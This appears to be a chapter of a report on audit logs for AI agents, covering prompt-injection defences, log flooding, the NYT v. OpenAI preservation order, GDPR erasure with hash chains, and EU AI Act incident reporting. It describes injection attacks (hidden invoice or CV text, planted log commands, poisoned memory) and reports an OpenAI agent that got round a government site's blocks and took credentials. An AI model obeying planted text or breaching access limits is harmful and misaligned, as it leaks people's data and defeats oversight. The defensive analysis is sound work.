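A detector can help find items for the restricted store, although it will miss some. *LogJack* found that Google's and Microsoft's detectors missed nearly all the planted commands inside log entries but recognised the same text when given it alone, so it makes sense to scan each field separately. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports that a filter raised detection from 25.0% to 94.5% on the paper's own collection of attacks, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless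 items. As with Copilot's flags, even a 0.1% rate could produce more false alarms than real detections in a large log.

### Limits on what an AI reader can do

David C recommends that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Strangers can write to many logs, so a model that reads those logs should have almost no power to act.

Telling an agent not to make repairs helps, but giving it no tool for running commands is more reliable, because it then can't run a planted command whatever it reads. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not to carry out repairs, seven of the eight ran the planted command in less than 2% of runs, but Llama still ran it in 30%.

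A firm that wants automatic repairs can let the agent propose a change and require a person to approve it. The approval request should show where the proposal came from, which the harness can take from its provenance labels. Otherwise the engineer may see only a convincing diagnosis with the correct server version. The system in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* goes further by preventing the model from composing commands.

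If the firm's log-reading agent tries to send an email and the harness blocks it, the firm should find out what the agent had just read. An attacker usually has to refine an attack, as David C points out, so failed tool calls may reveal it early.

### The objection that sanitising destroys evidence

An investigator could reasonably object to replacing an attacker's words with a placeholder, because the exact wording may identify the attacker, link several incidents or prove what the agent received. Manivannan and Alharthi consider it a failure if an attacker's text doesn't appear word for word in an incident report.

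The objection applies to any system that overwrites its only copy. AIOpsShield changes only what the agent sees and leaves the raw telemetry for people to inspect. The firm can also include the exact words in its report without showing them to the model that writes it. The model writes the placeholder "InvoiceText#7", and after it finishes, ordinary software replaces the placeholder with the text from the restricted store, escaped for display.

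Using a placeholder still has a real drawback, because a model given only the placeholder can't detect that an invoice contains a request for payroll files. The firm could give the text to a separate model without tools and have it answer fixed questions, such as whether the document contains a request to send files. The attack may still mislead that model, but the result would be a wrong answer in one field rather than a second leak.

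### Flooding the log

An attacker can hide an event without altering any record by adding thousands of others around it. This can overflow the log's buffer, and it can also overwhelm whoever reads the log. Pasquini and colleagues note that agents often read only the most recent telemetry. If an agent reads only the latest 500 entries, an attacker can steal a file and then trigger 500 error entries, and the agent won't see the theft even though the log is complete and its hash chain is valid.

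Letting the agent search further back may not help. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that an agent with access to a cloud account's full history will fill its input with retrieved records, nearly all of them harmless.

The firm can reduce the problem by summarising repeated entries before the agent reads them. With templates like those in AIOpsShield, 4,000 failed logins become one line with a count, even if the attacker used a different username each time. The firm should also keep emails and file access in a separate list, so that web errors can't push them out. The software should report how many entries the agent didn't read, so that nobody mistakes a partial search for a full one.

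An attacker can also flood the people who check flagged items. Suppose the attacker sends the firm 500 more invoices with hidden but harmless text, and the detector flags them all along with the malicious one. An analyst who opens 20 of the 501 at random has a 4% chance of finding the malicious invoice. If the payroll files have already leaked, the analyst can instead start from the outgoing email and follow its lineage back to the invoice.

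If the agent refused the request, the analyst has no outgoing email to start from but can group the flags by sender. Decoys from the supplier's account would draw attention to that account. If the decoys came from other addresses, the supplier's invoice would stand out as the only flagged item from a company the firm already pays.

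## The New York Times preservation order: retention and privacy

A firm that stores the exact text of every email and invoice its agent reads will also store personal information about many people, most of whom have nothing to do with an attack. Firms usually limit this by deleting old records on a schedule. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The lawsuit was about copyright, but a court could issue a similar order for an agent's audit log.

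### What the court ordered

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. The case is now one of about a dozen before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Times and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of its conversations, because the logs might show ChatGPT repeating their articles.

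In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had sent figures suggesting it was deleting many chats. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

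The order didn't cover every OpenAI customer. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer (Lightcap, 2025) lists who was affected and how long the company normally kept their data at the time.

| Service | Normal retention | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes |
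| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days | No |
| API, through which other companies' software uses the models | 30 days in OpenAI's logs | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs the text | No, since there was nothing to preserve |

OpenAI could already keep data longer for legal or security reasons. If the agent in the invoice case had used the ordinary API, the order would have covered the supplier's invoice and anything the agent read in the payroll folder.

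The next day OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, saying the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang refused on 16 May. In a formal objection in June, OpenAI (2025) told Stein that the order ignored users' decisions about their data and that no evidence justified such a broad demand. Stein rejected the objection. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

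Someone who attacks an agent through its chat window has a similar reason to delete the conversation, so a firm shouldn't let users erase the only record of what they typed. But most people who delete a chat have innocent reasons, and the order required OpenAI to keep their chats too.

The publishers and OpenAI eventually agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve chats. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the agreement on 9 October 2025 in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The duty ended as of 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the users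 were. The order gives no reason for the European exception, but the exception removed most of the conflict with European privacy law.

### What the publishers received

The publishers' main sample consisted of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, not the chats saved under the order. OpenAI set aside data from April to September 2025, and said that October that it wasn't handing any of it over "at this time".

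OpenAI says the publishers originally demanded 1.4 billion conversations. *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company offered to search the sample of 20 million and hand over only conversations that might contain text from Times articles. In a court filing that November, OpenAI (2025) argued that even the publishers accepted that only 0.001–0.006% of the sample was potentially relevant. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, and the other 19.99 million or so would belong to people with no connection to the case.

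Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He also upheld her rejection of OpenAI's offer to search the sample itself instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. OpenAI said that only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants would see the conversations.

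News Plaintiffs (2026), a court filing by the publishers, reports that OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the first version of the data. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI could supply a less redacted version about five weeks later because it had redacted a copy. A firm that redacts its only copy of an attack cannot recover what it removed. The risk of losing evidence is greater with attacks than with copyright, since an automatic redaction tool will probably remove the attacker's email address and bank account, which look like anyone else's personal details.

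In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for, among other things, deleting logs after the preservation order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denies violating the order or misrepresenting its ability to search its data.

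The publishers overstate when they say that OpenAI took no steps to comply, because the agreement they signed in October 2025 refers to data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order. But those tables may have omitted some logs that OpenAI should have kept. If OpenAI had given the publishers a signed list of fingerprints when they agreed on the sample, both sides could have seen which conversations later went missing.

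The publishers also allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions, making them unsearchable. An OpenAI engineer told the court he knew of no earlier case in which the company had retrieved individual conversations from its main offline storage. A firm may keep its logs for years and still be unable to find the one it needs, so it should occasionally try to retrieve an old record.

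Other companies can expect similar demands. *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), an article by the US law firm Katten, says that courts generally treat prompts, outputs and conversation logs like any other electronic records. Once the company in the invoice case expects a lawsuit over the leaked payroll files, it has to stop its software from deleting the relevant logs.

### How long an attack can wait

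A month is often too short for attacks that go through an agent's memory. Suppose the accounts agent reads a doctored supplier page on 1 March and saves the false bank details. The firm pays this supplier quarterly, so the agent doesn't use the note until 3 June. The supplier complains about the missing payment on 30 June, and the investigation takes two weeks. The firm would need the original page text for

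94 days (waiting) + 27 days (discovery) + 14 days (investigation) = 135 days.

With a 30-day limit, the software would have deleted the text on 31 March. The investigator would find the note but nothing to show where it came from.

Other model providers' published terms in 2025 wouldn't have helped much. Anthropic normally deleted business customers' API traffic within 30 days, but it could keep text flagged for breaking its usage policy for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Google kept Gemini API traffic for 55 days to look for abuse, and Microsoft kept Azure OpenAI traffic for up to 30 days for the same purpose. All three offered some customers service without this storage. Providers change these terms, so a firm should check its current contract.

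Longer retention of flagged text helps only if the provider's classifier detects the attack, and classifiers designed to catch customers breaking the rules may well miss a false account number on a supplier's page. The provider keeps this data for its own purposes and may not give the customer a copy. If the firm has a zero-retention agreement, it has no backup from the provider. In each case, the firm needs its own audit log.

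The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems would have been long enough in this example. But a note can take effect after any fixed period has ended, so the harness should keep the source text as long as any memory derived from it, and for a few months afterwards. A firm that doesn't want to keep old web pages for years can make memories expire.

### What European law allows

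The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable living person. Three of its rules conflict with an append-only log:

- Data minimisation: a firm may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.
- Storage limitation: it may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.
- Erasure: in many situations, people can require it to delete data about them.

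These rules also protect people the firm has never dealt with. The attacker who broke into the supplier's email account might send a long thread that includes an accountant's mobile number and a remark about a colleague's illness. The agent reads the whole thread, and the harness stores it. The colleague has the same rights over that remark as a customer would, although she doesn't know the firm has it. The GDPR normally requires a firm to tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, with exceptions such as when contacting them would take disproportionate effort.

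The GDPR doesn't prohibit keeping records of an attack. Security is a recognised reason for processing personal data, and a firm can refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation. The obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so an American court order isn't enough. A company under such an order needs another justification for keeping the data, such as defending itself in the lawsuit.

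In 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, recommended keeping security logs for six months to a year in most cases, and accepted longer periods when a firm can justify them. This recommendation covered ordinary logs of who accessed what. A log with the full text of emails is more intrusive, so a firm would need better reasons to keep it for a year.

### Why a plain fingerprint can reveal a phone number

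If the email thread is part of a hash chain, the firm can't delete the mention of the colleague's illness without breaking the chain. So it has to store the text separately and put only a fingerprint in the chain, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do in the Flight Recorder. The firm can then delete the text, and an auditor can still check that nobody has removed or reordered the events.

The fingerprint that remains can still reveal personal data, because anyone can hash every possible value and look for a match. One high-end graphics card can compute roughly 20 billion SHA-256 hashes a second.

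| Hidden value | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| A British mobile number (07 and nine more digits) | 10⁹ | 0.05 seconds |
| Any ten-digit phone number | 10¹⁰ | 0.5 seconds |
| Any 15-digit number, the longest international format | 10¹⁵ | about 14 hours |
| A phone number joined to a secret random 128-bit value | more than 10³⁸ | over 10²⁰ years |

A whole email is much harder to guess from its fingerprint, but someone with a copy can confirm that the agent read it. Someone who knows everything in a standard payroll letter except the salary can try every plausible salary almost instantly.

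A keyed hash prevents this. The software computes the fingerprint from the text and a secret key, so nobody without the key can test a guess. If the firm uses one key for the whole log, the same phone number always gets the same fingerprint, and an investigator can see that it appeared in 50 emails. This helps group attacks, but it also lets anyone with the log follow one person through it. The firm can avoid this by adding a different random value to each record, but then the fingerprints no longer match.

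The firm should store the random value with the encrypted text, so that an auditor permitted to read the text also gets the value and can check the fingerprint. Once the firm destroys both, the fingerprint in the chain no longer helps anyone guess the text.

The same method makes it possible to redact part of a record. The software gives each field its own random value and fingerprint, and computes the event's fingerprint from these:

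H(event) = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h₈), where hⱼ = H(rⱼ ‖ fieldⱼ).

Here rⱼ is the random value for field j. The firm can show its insurer the field containing the white line and replace the field that mentions the colleague's illness with its fingerprint. The insurer can still check the whole event against the log's root. The software has to split the text into fields before it computes the fingerprints, because splitting it later would change the chain.

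### Erasing text by destroying its key

A firm can't always delete every copy of the text, because some may be in old backups, on write-once disks, or with an outside party. If every copy is encrypted, the firm can destroy the key instead, which makes them all unreadable at once.

In the Flight Recorder, one master secret produces a key for each epoch, and each epoch key produces a key for each event:

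K_t = HKDF(master, epoch ID)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event ID)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and it always gives the same output for the same inputs.

This is convenient for showing an auditor selected events, but it makes erasure harder. Suppose the email thread is event 41 of epoch 7 and the firm deletes that event's key. The event ID is still in the log, unencrypted, so anyone with the epoch key can recompute the deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the firm has to destroy the epoch's key material or "re-wrap" it, which means using a new secret to encrypt the keys it wants to keep.

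By the same reasoning, destroying the epoch key isn't enough while the master secret exists, because the firm can recompute epoch 7's key from it. To erase event 41 for good, the firm would have to do the following:

1. Compute the keys of all the events it wants to keep.
2. Encrypt those keys under a new secret that has no connection to the old one.
3. Destroy the old master secret, the old epoch keys, the key for event 41 and every backup of them.

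For a log of 100,000 events, the retained keys take up only about 3.2 megabytes, and the software doesn't have to re-encrypt any emails. Still, doing this for every request would be tedious and risky, because a mistake in the first step loses evidence permanently. A firm that expects erasure requests would do better to give each event an independent random key from the start and keep the keys in a table. It can then erase an event by deleting one row, but the table's backups have to expire quickly, or the row will survive in them.

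The event's fingerprint also remains in the log after the key is destroyed. The Flight Recorder computes the fingerprint from the unencrypted content, so someone could still test guesses about the content against it unless the content includes a random value.

European regulators partly accept this. In 2018 CNIL said that for blockchains, which have the same problem, destroying the key or the separately stored data brings a firm closer to the effect of erasure, but it did not call this full erasure. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, advised against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. The board considers personal data still personal after it is encrypted or hashed, and warned that a firm that hasn't planned for deletion might have to delete the entire chain.

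In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people. An insurer that holds only the log's roots would probably benefit from this ruling, but the firm would not, because it has the keys.

Separate storage with real deletion is therefore the safest option, and destroying the encryption keys is reasonable for copies that the firm can't reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the country, on how long the firm keeps its records, and on whether the remaining details could identify someone. The Flight Recorder leaves the tool name and the time unencrypted, so a colleague who saw a call to a tool named "sick_leave_request" at 9:14 on Monday might guess whose request it was.

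A firm also has to find every copy of the information it should erase. The agent may have mentioned the colleague's illness in a summary or a saved memory, and deleting the audit log's copy achieves little if the agent still has the information in memory. The firm can find these copies using the same lineage records it uses to trace an attack forward from a bad page.

An operator could erase embarrassing evidence and claim the GDPR required it. The log should therefore record every erasure, with the event's identifier, the legal reason, the person who approved it and the time. This record must not repeat the erased information. The software should also block the erasure of events that are part of an open investigation or lawsuit until a named person has reviewed the request.

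### Storing everything or only what looks suspicious

A firm could avoid most of these problems by storing full text only when a detector flags it. The company in the earlier Copilot example would then store about 1,090 texts a month (90 attacks and 1,000 false alarms) instead of a million, which is much better for privacy.

It would have no text for the 10 attacks the classifier missed, which are the ones it most needs to study. Also keeping a random 1% of unflagged items wouldn't help much, since the sample would have about a 90% chance of containing none of the 10 (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

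The publishers had a similar objection to OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself. A search finds only what someone knows how to look for, and anyone who receives only the matches can't check what the search missed. The publishers at least knew the text of their own articles, whereas a firm usually doesn't know how an attack is worded until the attack has succeeded.

Triggered storage also starts too late to capture attacks through memory. If the first sign of trouble is a strange payment in June, a detector that starts recording then will miss the page from March. Some systems keep a short buffer of recent text and save it when an alarm goes off, but here the buffer would have to go back three months.

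There is still a strong case for storing less, because full storage creates a large collection of private text that an intruder could steal or an opponent in a lawsuit could demand. A court can also override a company's promise to delete data, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to keep data that the company had promised users it would delete within 30 days. Encryption doesn't keep the text from a court if the company has the keys, because the court can order the company to decrypt it.

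Storing all the text for a limited time seems justified for an agent that can send email, open payroll files or change bank details. The firm could keep the text for six months, encrypted and open only to a few investigators, then destroy the keys. It would keep flagged items longer, along with the sources of any memory still in use. Just before each batch expires, the firm could run its newest detector over the text, which might catch some attacks the old one missed. An agent that only summarises public web pages, and has no memory or access to private files, can do much less damage, so storing only what the detector flags would be enough.

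## The EU AI Act and incident reporting: logs as a basis for accountability

For most agents, a firm can decide what to log and how long to keep it. But the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires automatic logs, a minimum storage period and reports of serious incidents for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It doesn't specify what an agent's log should contain, or how an outsider could check that nobody has edited it.

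### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems by their purpose, not by how autonomous they are. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, border control and policing. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

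The invoice agent would normally fall outside both lists, even though it can send the payroll folder to a stranger. An agent that the same firm used to rank job applicants would be high-risk. An applicant can hide white text in a CV as easily as an attacker can hide it in an invoice. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as converting CVs to a common layout, provided they don't profile people.

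Under Article 25, a firm also takes on the strictest duties, those of a provider (normally the developer), if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A manager could make the firm a provider without noticing by setting up the invoice agent to choose which applicants to interview.

The logging duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the start dates from August 2026 and August 2027. A system already on the market before its new start date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date.

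Pustozerova and colleagues say that Article 73, on incident reports, takes effect on 2 August 2026, because the postponement concerns the high-risk requirements in Chapter III and Article 73 is in another chapter. But the article applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems are also in Chapter III, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

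### What the logs must do

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which runs the system | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months, monitoring the system, and telling the provider and the authorities about serious incidents |
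| 73 | The provider | Reporting serious incidents to a national authority |

Article 12 defines the content of the logs by their purpose. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may become a risk or change substantially, help the provider monitor the system after its sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

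The Act lists specific log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Logs from these systems must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act names no fields for agents' tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

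A provider could argue that "document read, 9:14" is a sufficient record of an event. If the document was a CV with a hidden instruction, the log would show that the agent opened it but not what the instruction said. An authority could reply that such a log doesn't help identify risks, which is one of the purposes the Act requires logs to serve.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. Many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check something, and a list of system events may not show that. This reasonably describes the case of the clerk who approved "reconciliation files". The paper's reading of the law is less certain, because Article 12 requires records of relevant events but doesn't mention how people divided the work.

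Companies must keep logs for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose requires it, though other laws, especially on personal data, can change this period. They only have to keep the logs they control. If a vendor hosts the agent and stores the model's inputs, while the firm stores the tool calls, each has to keep only its own part, and an investigator needs both to connect a CV to a decision.

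Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or write-once storage. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use or output, and an authority might expect this to include some protection for the log. But protection against outsiders wouldn't stop a provider or deployer from editing its own log before an authority demands it.

### When a firm has to report an attack

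The Act defines a serious incident by its harm. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Pustozerova and colleagues note that compromising an agent isn't reportable in itself. If hidden text in a CV moved one applicant to the top of a list, the attack would have fully succeeded, but the provider might not have to report it unless the result also broke a law, such as the ban on discrimination. A near miss, in which the agent refused the instruction, would be even further from requiring a report.

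In the invoice case, privacy law would probably require a report even though the AI Act wouldn't. The leaked payroll files contain personal data, so the GDPR normally gives the firm 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the data protection authority.

Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first. An investigator with lineage records might find the link in an afternoon, but a provider with poor records still has to meet the same deadline.

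Before informing the authorities, the provider must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. For an agent, such changes could include editing its instructions or clearing its memory. The provider still needs to stop the attack, so it should save a copy of the agent's context, memory and software before changing anything.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the voluntary Code of Practice for these developers the most detailed EU text on incident reporting. Signatories have five days to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, so the Code covers some compromises that Article 73 does not. The Code also notes that nobody can fully reconstruct an incident afterwards, so developers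 have to decide in advance what to record.

### Standards for the missing details

Companies usually learn from technical standards how to meet a general requirement in EU law. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is the closest match for Article 12. It sets out what a logging system should be able to do and how to structure information about events. It went to national standards bodies as a draft in 2025. European bodies have also drafted a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Publication alone wouldn't give either standard the legal effect of a cited one.

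Pustozerova and colleagues describe two related international documents. ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, covers external control of AI systems. ISO/IEC 42105, a final draft when they wrote, covers human oversight. A firm could use them to decide when an agent must hand control to a person, but would still have to decide how to record the handover.

In the United States, NIST has so far mostly asked questions about agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, its cybersecurity centre asked how to log agents' actions and intentions in a tamper-proof, verifiable way. NIST's older catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes cryptographic protection of audit logs. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, but it is voluntary for most private firms. NIST has also been preparing versions of it for AI systems, including agents. A firm that needs a requirement for a supplier's contract today could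 use the existing control on audit logs.

Several people have submitted formats for agent audit trails as Internet-Drafts to the IETF, which develops many internet standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft. It expires after six months unless its author renews it, and the IETF does not endorse it. A draft may contain a good design, but a vendor that follows one misleads its customers if it advertises its log as following "an IETF standard".

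### What an incident report should contain

Neither the Act nor these standards yet provide a form for reporting an attack on an agent. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a developer or deployer should put in every report from what it should keep for investigators who ask.

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component |
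| System | The exact version, links to public documentation, and harmless settings such as the random seed | Training details, a history of changes, and a secure way to run the same version |
| Tools | Each tool's version, functions and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, how it got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

They organise possible causes into three groups: the system's design, its circumstances, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Causes in different groups need different fixes. In the invoice case, the firm could filter hidden text (design), block mail from the compromised account (circumstances), or ask the developer why the model treated a supplier's document as an instruction (agent error).

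Ezell and colleagues mainly considered accidents. Pustozerova and colleagues add information an investigator needs when someone has caused an incident on purpose, such as the messages between agents and the chain of people and agents that passed on the task. Their proposed report also lists both the tools the agent used and those available to it. For the invoice agent, the report would show that it could have emailed anyone, though it may have used its mailbox only once that morning.

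The authentication tokens that an agent used show whose authority lay behind each tool call. A working token also lets anyone who holds it act with that authority, so an incident report should contain an identifier for the token and never the token itself.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might also attack a company just to trigger a mandatory report and read the confidential details in it. They suggest using standard categories instead of free text, with different versions of the report for the public, for researchers trying to reproduce the incident, and for courts. But the categories can't be too detailed, because a report of a memory attack on a recruitment agent at a mid-sized port operator would identify the company without naming it.

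Public databases can't fill the gap, because they depend largely on news articles and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues think governments are best placed to collect the rest, since they can require reports and compare them across companies. But regulators may lack the technical staff to analyse the reports, and if only a regulator sees the logs, the public has to trust its conclusions.

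### The Services Australia breach

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. As part of the agent's training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicines, and the site publishes Medicare statistics. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions. The dispute that followed was about the same kinds of records, although no attacker had planted an instruction.

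Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released in November after a senator requested them. Times in the table are in eastern Australian time. The last date comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the site |
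| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches Australia |

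Many accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, date the breach to 18 June. Both dates are right, because it was 19 June in Australia but still 18 June in California and in UTC. OpenAI likewise sent its email on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in California. Combining the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email gives a delay of 84 days instead of 83. A day hardly matters here, but it could decide whether a company met a two-day deadline, so every log entry should include its time zone.

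The records show to the minute how long Services Australia took to read the email, but for OpenAI, the public knows only that the security team had documented the breach by a certain date. The company was using AI models to search billions of runs, so a model may have flagged this one before any person looked at it. To establish when OpenAI knew, an investigator would need to find out when the run was flagged, when someone first opened it, and when someone judged it to be a breach. A law whose deadline starts when a company "becomes aware" also has to specify which of these times counts.

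OpenAI's accounts of what the agent took also differ. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the fuller account reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) says that the model retrieved internal files and credentials. The review may have found more in the 18 days between the email and the apology. If OpenAI kept dated versions of its findings, they would show whether it had already seen the credentials when it sent the email. The agent's transcript can't show this, because it records what the agent did in June, not what OpenAI's staff had read by September.

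The agency's own logs could provide an independent check on OpenAI's account. OpenAI's email mentioned one small test file that the agent had created and read back, whereas The Paypers' *Australia probes OpenAI over AI agent health site breach* reports that Albanese said the model had written data to a government database. A transcript shows the commands the agent sent, and the server's records could show which ones changed something. Services Australia didn't detect the breach, but its server may still have logged it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

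Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first, but that it should have warned those affected with the partial information it had. Notes from the 29 days between 12 August and the email could test this explanation by showing whether staff worked on the case daily or left it alone. The agency has also been slow to report breaches. According to an audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, it reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them.

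The EU's rules probably wouldn't have required an earlier report, even if the website had belonged to an EU country. The AI Act largely exempts systems that a company is still developing, the task wasn't on the high-risk list, and reading aggregate statistics isn't a serious incident. If the 15-day limit had applied, and OpenAI had become aware of the incident on 12 August, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the email. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. To cover a case like this, the duty would have to apply to unauthorised access even when it causes no harm.

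The case also supports keeping logs longer than six months. When Kwon testified in October 2026, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have looked back only to April.

### How a log becomes evidence

If the employees in the invoice case sue the firm over the leaked payroll files, either side may want to use the agent's log. Rules differ between countries, but a court will usually want to know whether the log is what the party says it is and who could have changed it. Under US federal rules, the first step is authentication, which requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is genuine. Since 2017, a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes, and may not need to testify.

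Matching hashes prove that a copy of a log is accurate, but the original could still be false. In Britain, for example, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted between 1999 and 2015, many on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon, which showed shortfalls in their branches. Courts presumed that the computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. But Horizon had faults, and its supplier's staff could change branch accounts remotely. An accused person who doesn't control a system can rarely find evidence of its faults, so a firm that relies on an agent's log should also disclose the software's known errors and who had access to it.

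The chain of custody is the written history of a piece of evidence after someone collects it. For the agent's log, it would record who exported it, when, and with what program, the hash of the file, and everyone who held it afterwards. A gap usually makes the evidence less persuasive but doesn't exclude it. In the invoice case, this history starts a week after the attack, and until then only the firm held the log. A hash chain whose roots an outsider already holds can help show whether anyone changed the log during that week.

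The hearsay rule shouldn't prevent a party from using the white line itself in court. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that the statement is true, and courts restrict its use. A party would offer the white line to show what the agent received, not to prove that the payroll files were needed for reconciliation. The clerk's message approving the email is a person's statement and may need an exception, such as the one for routine business records.

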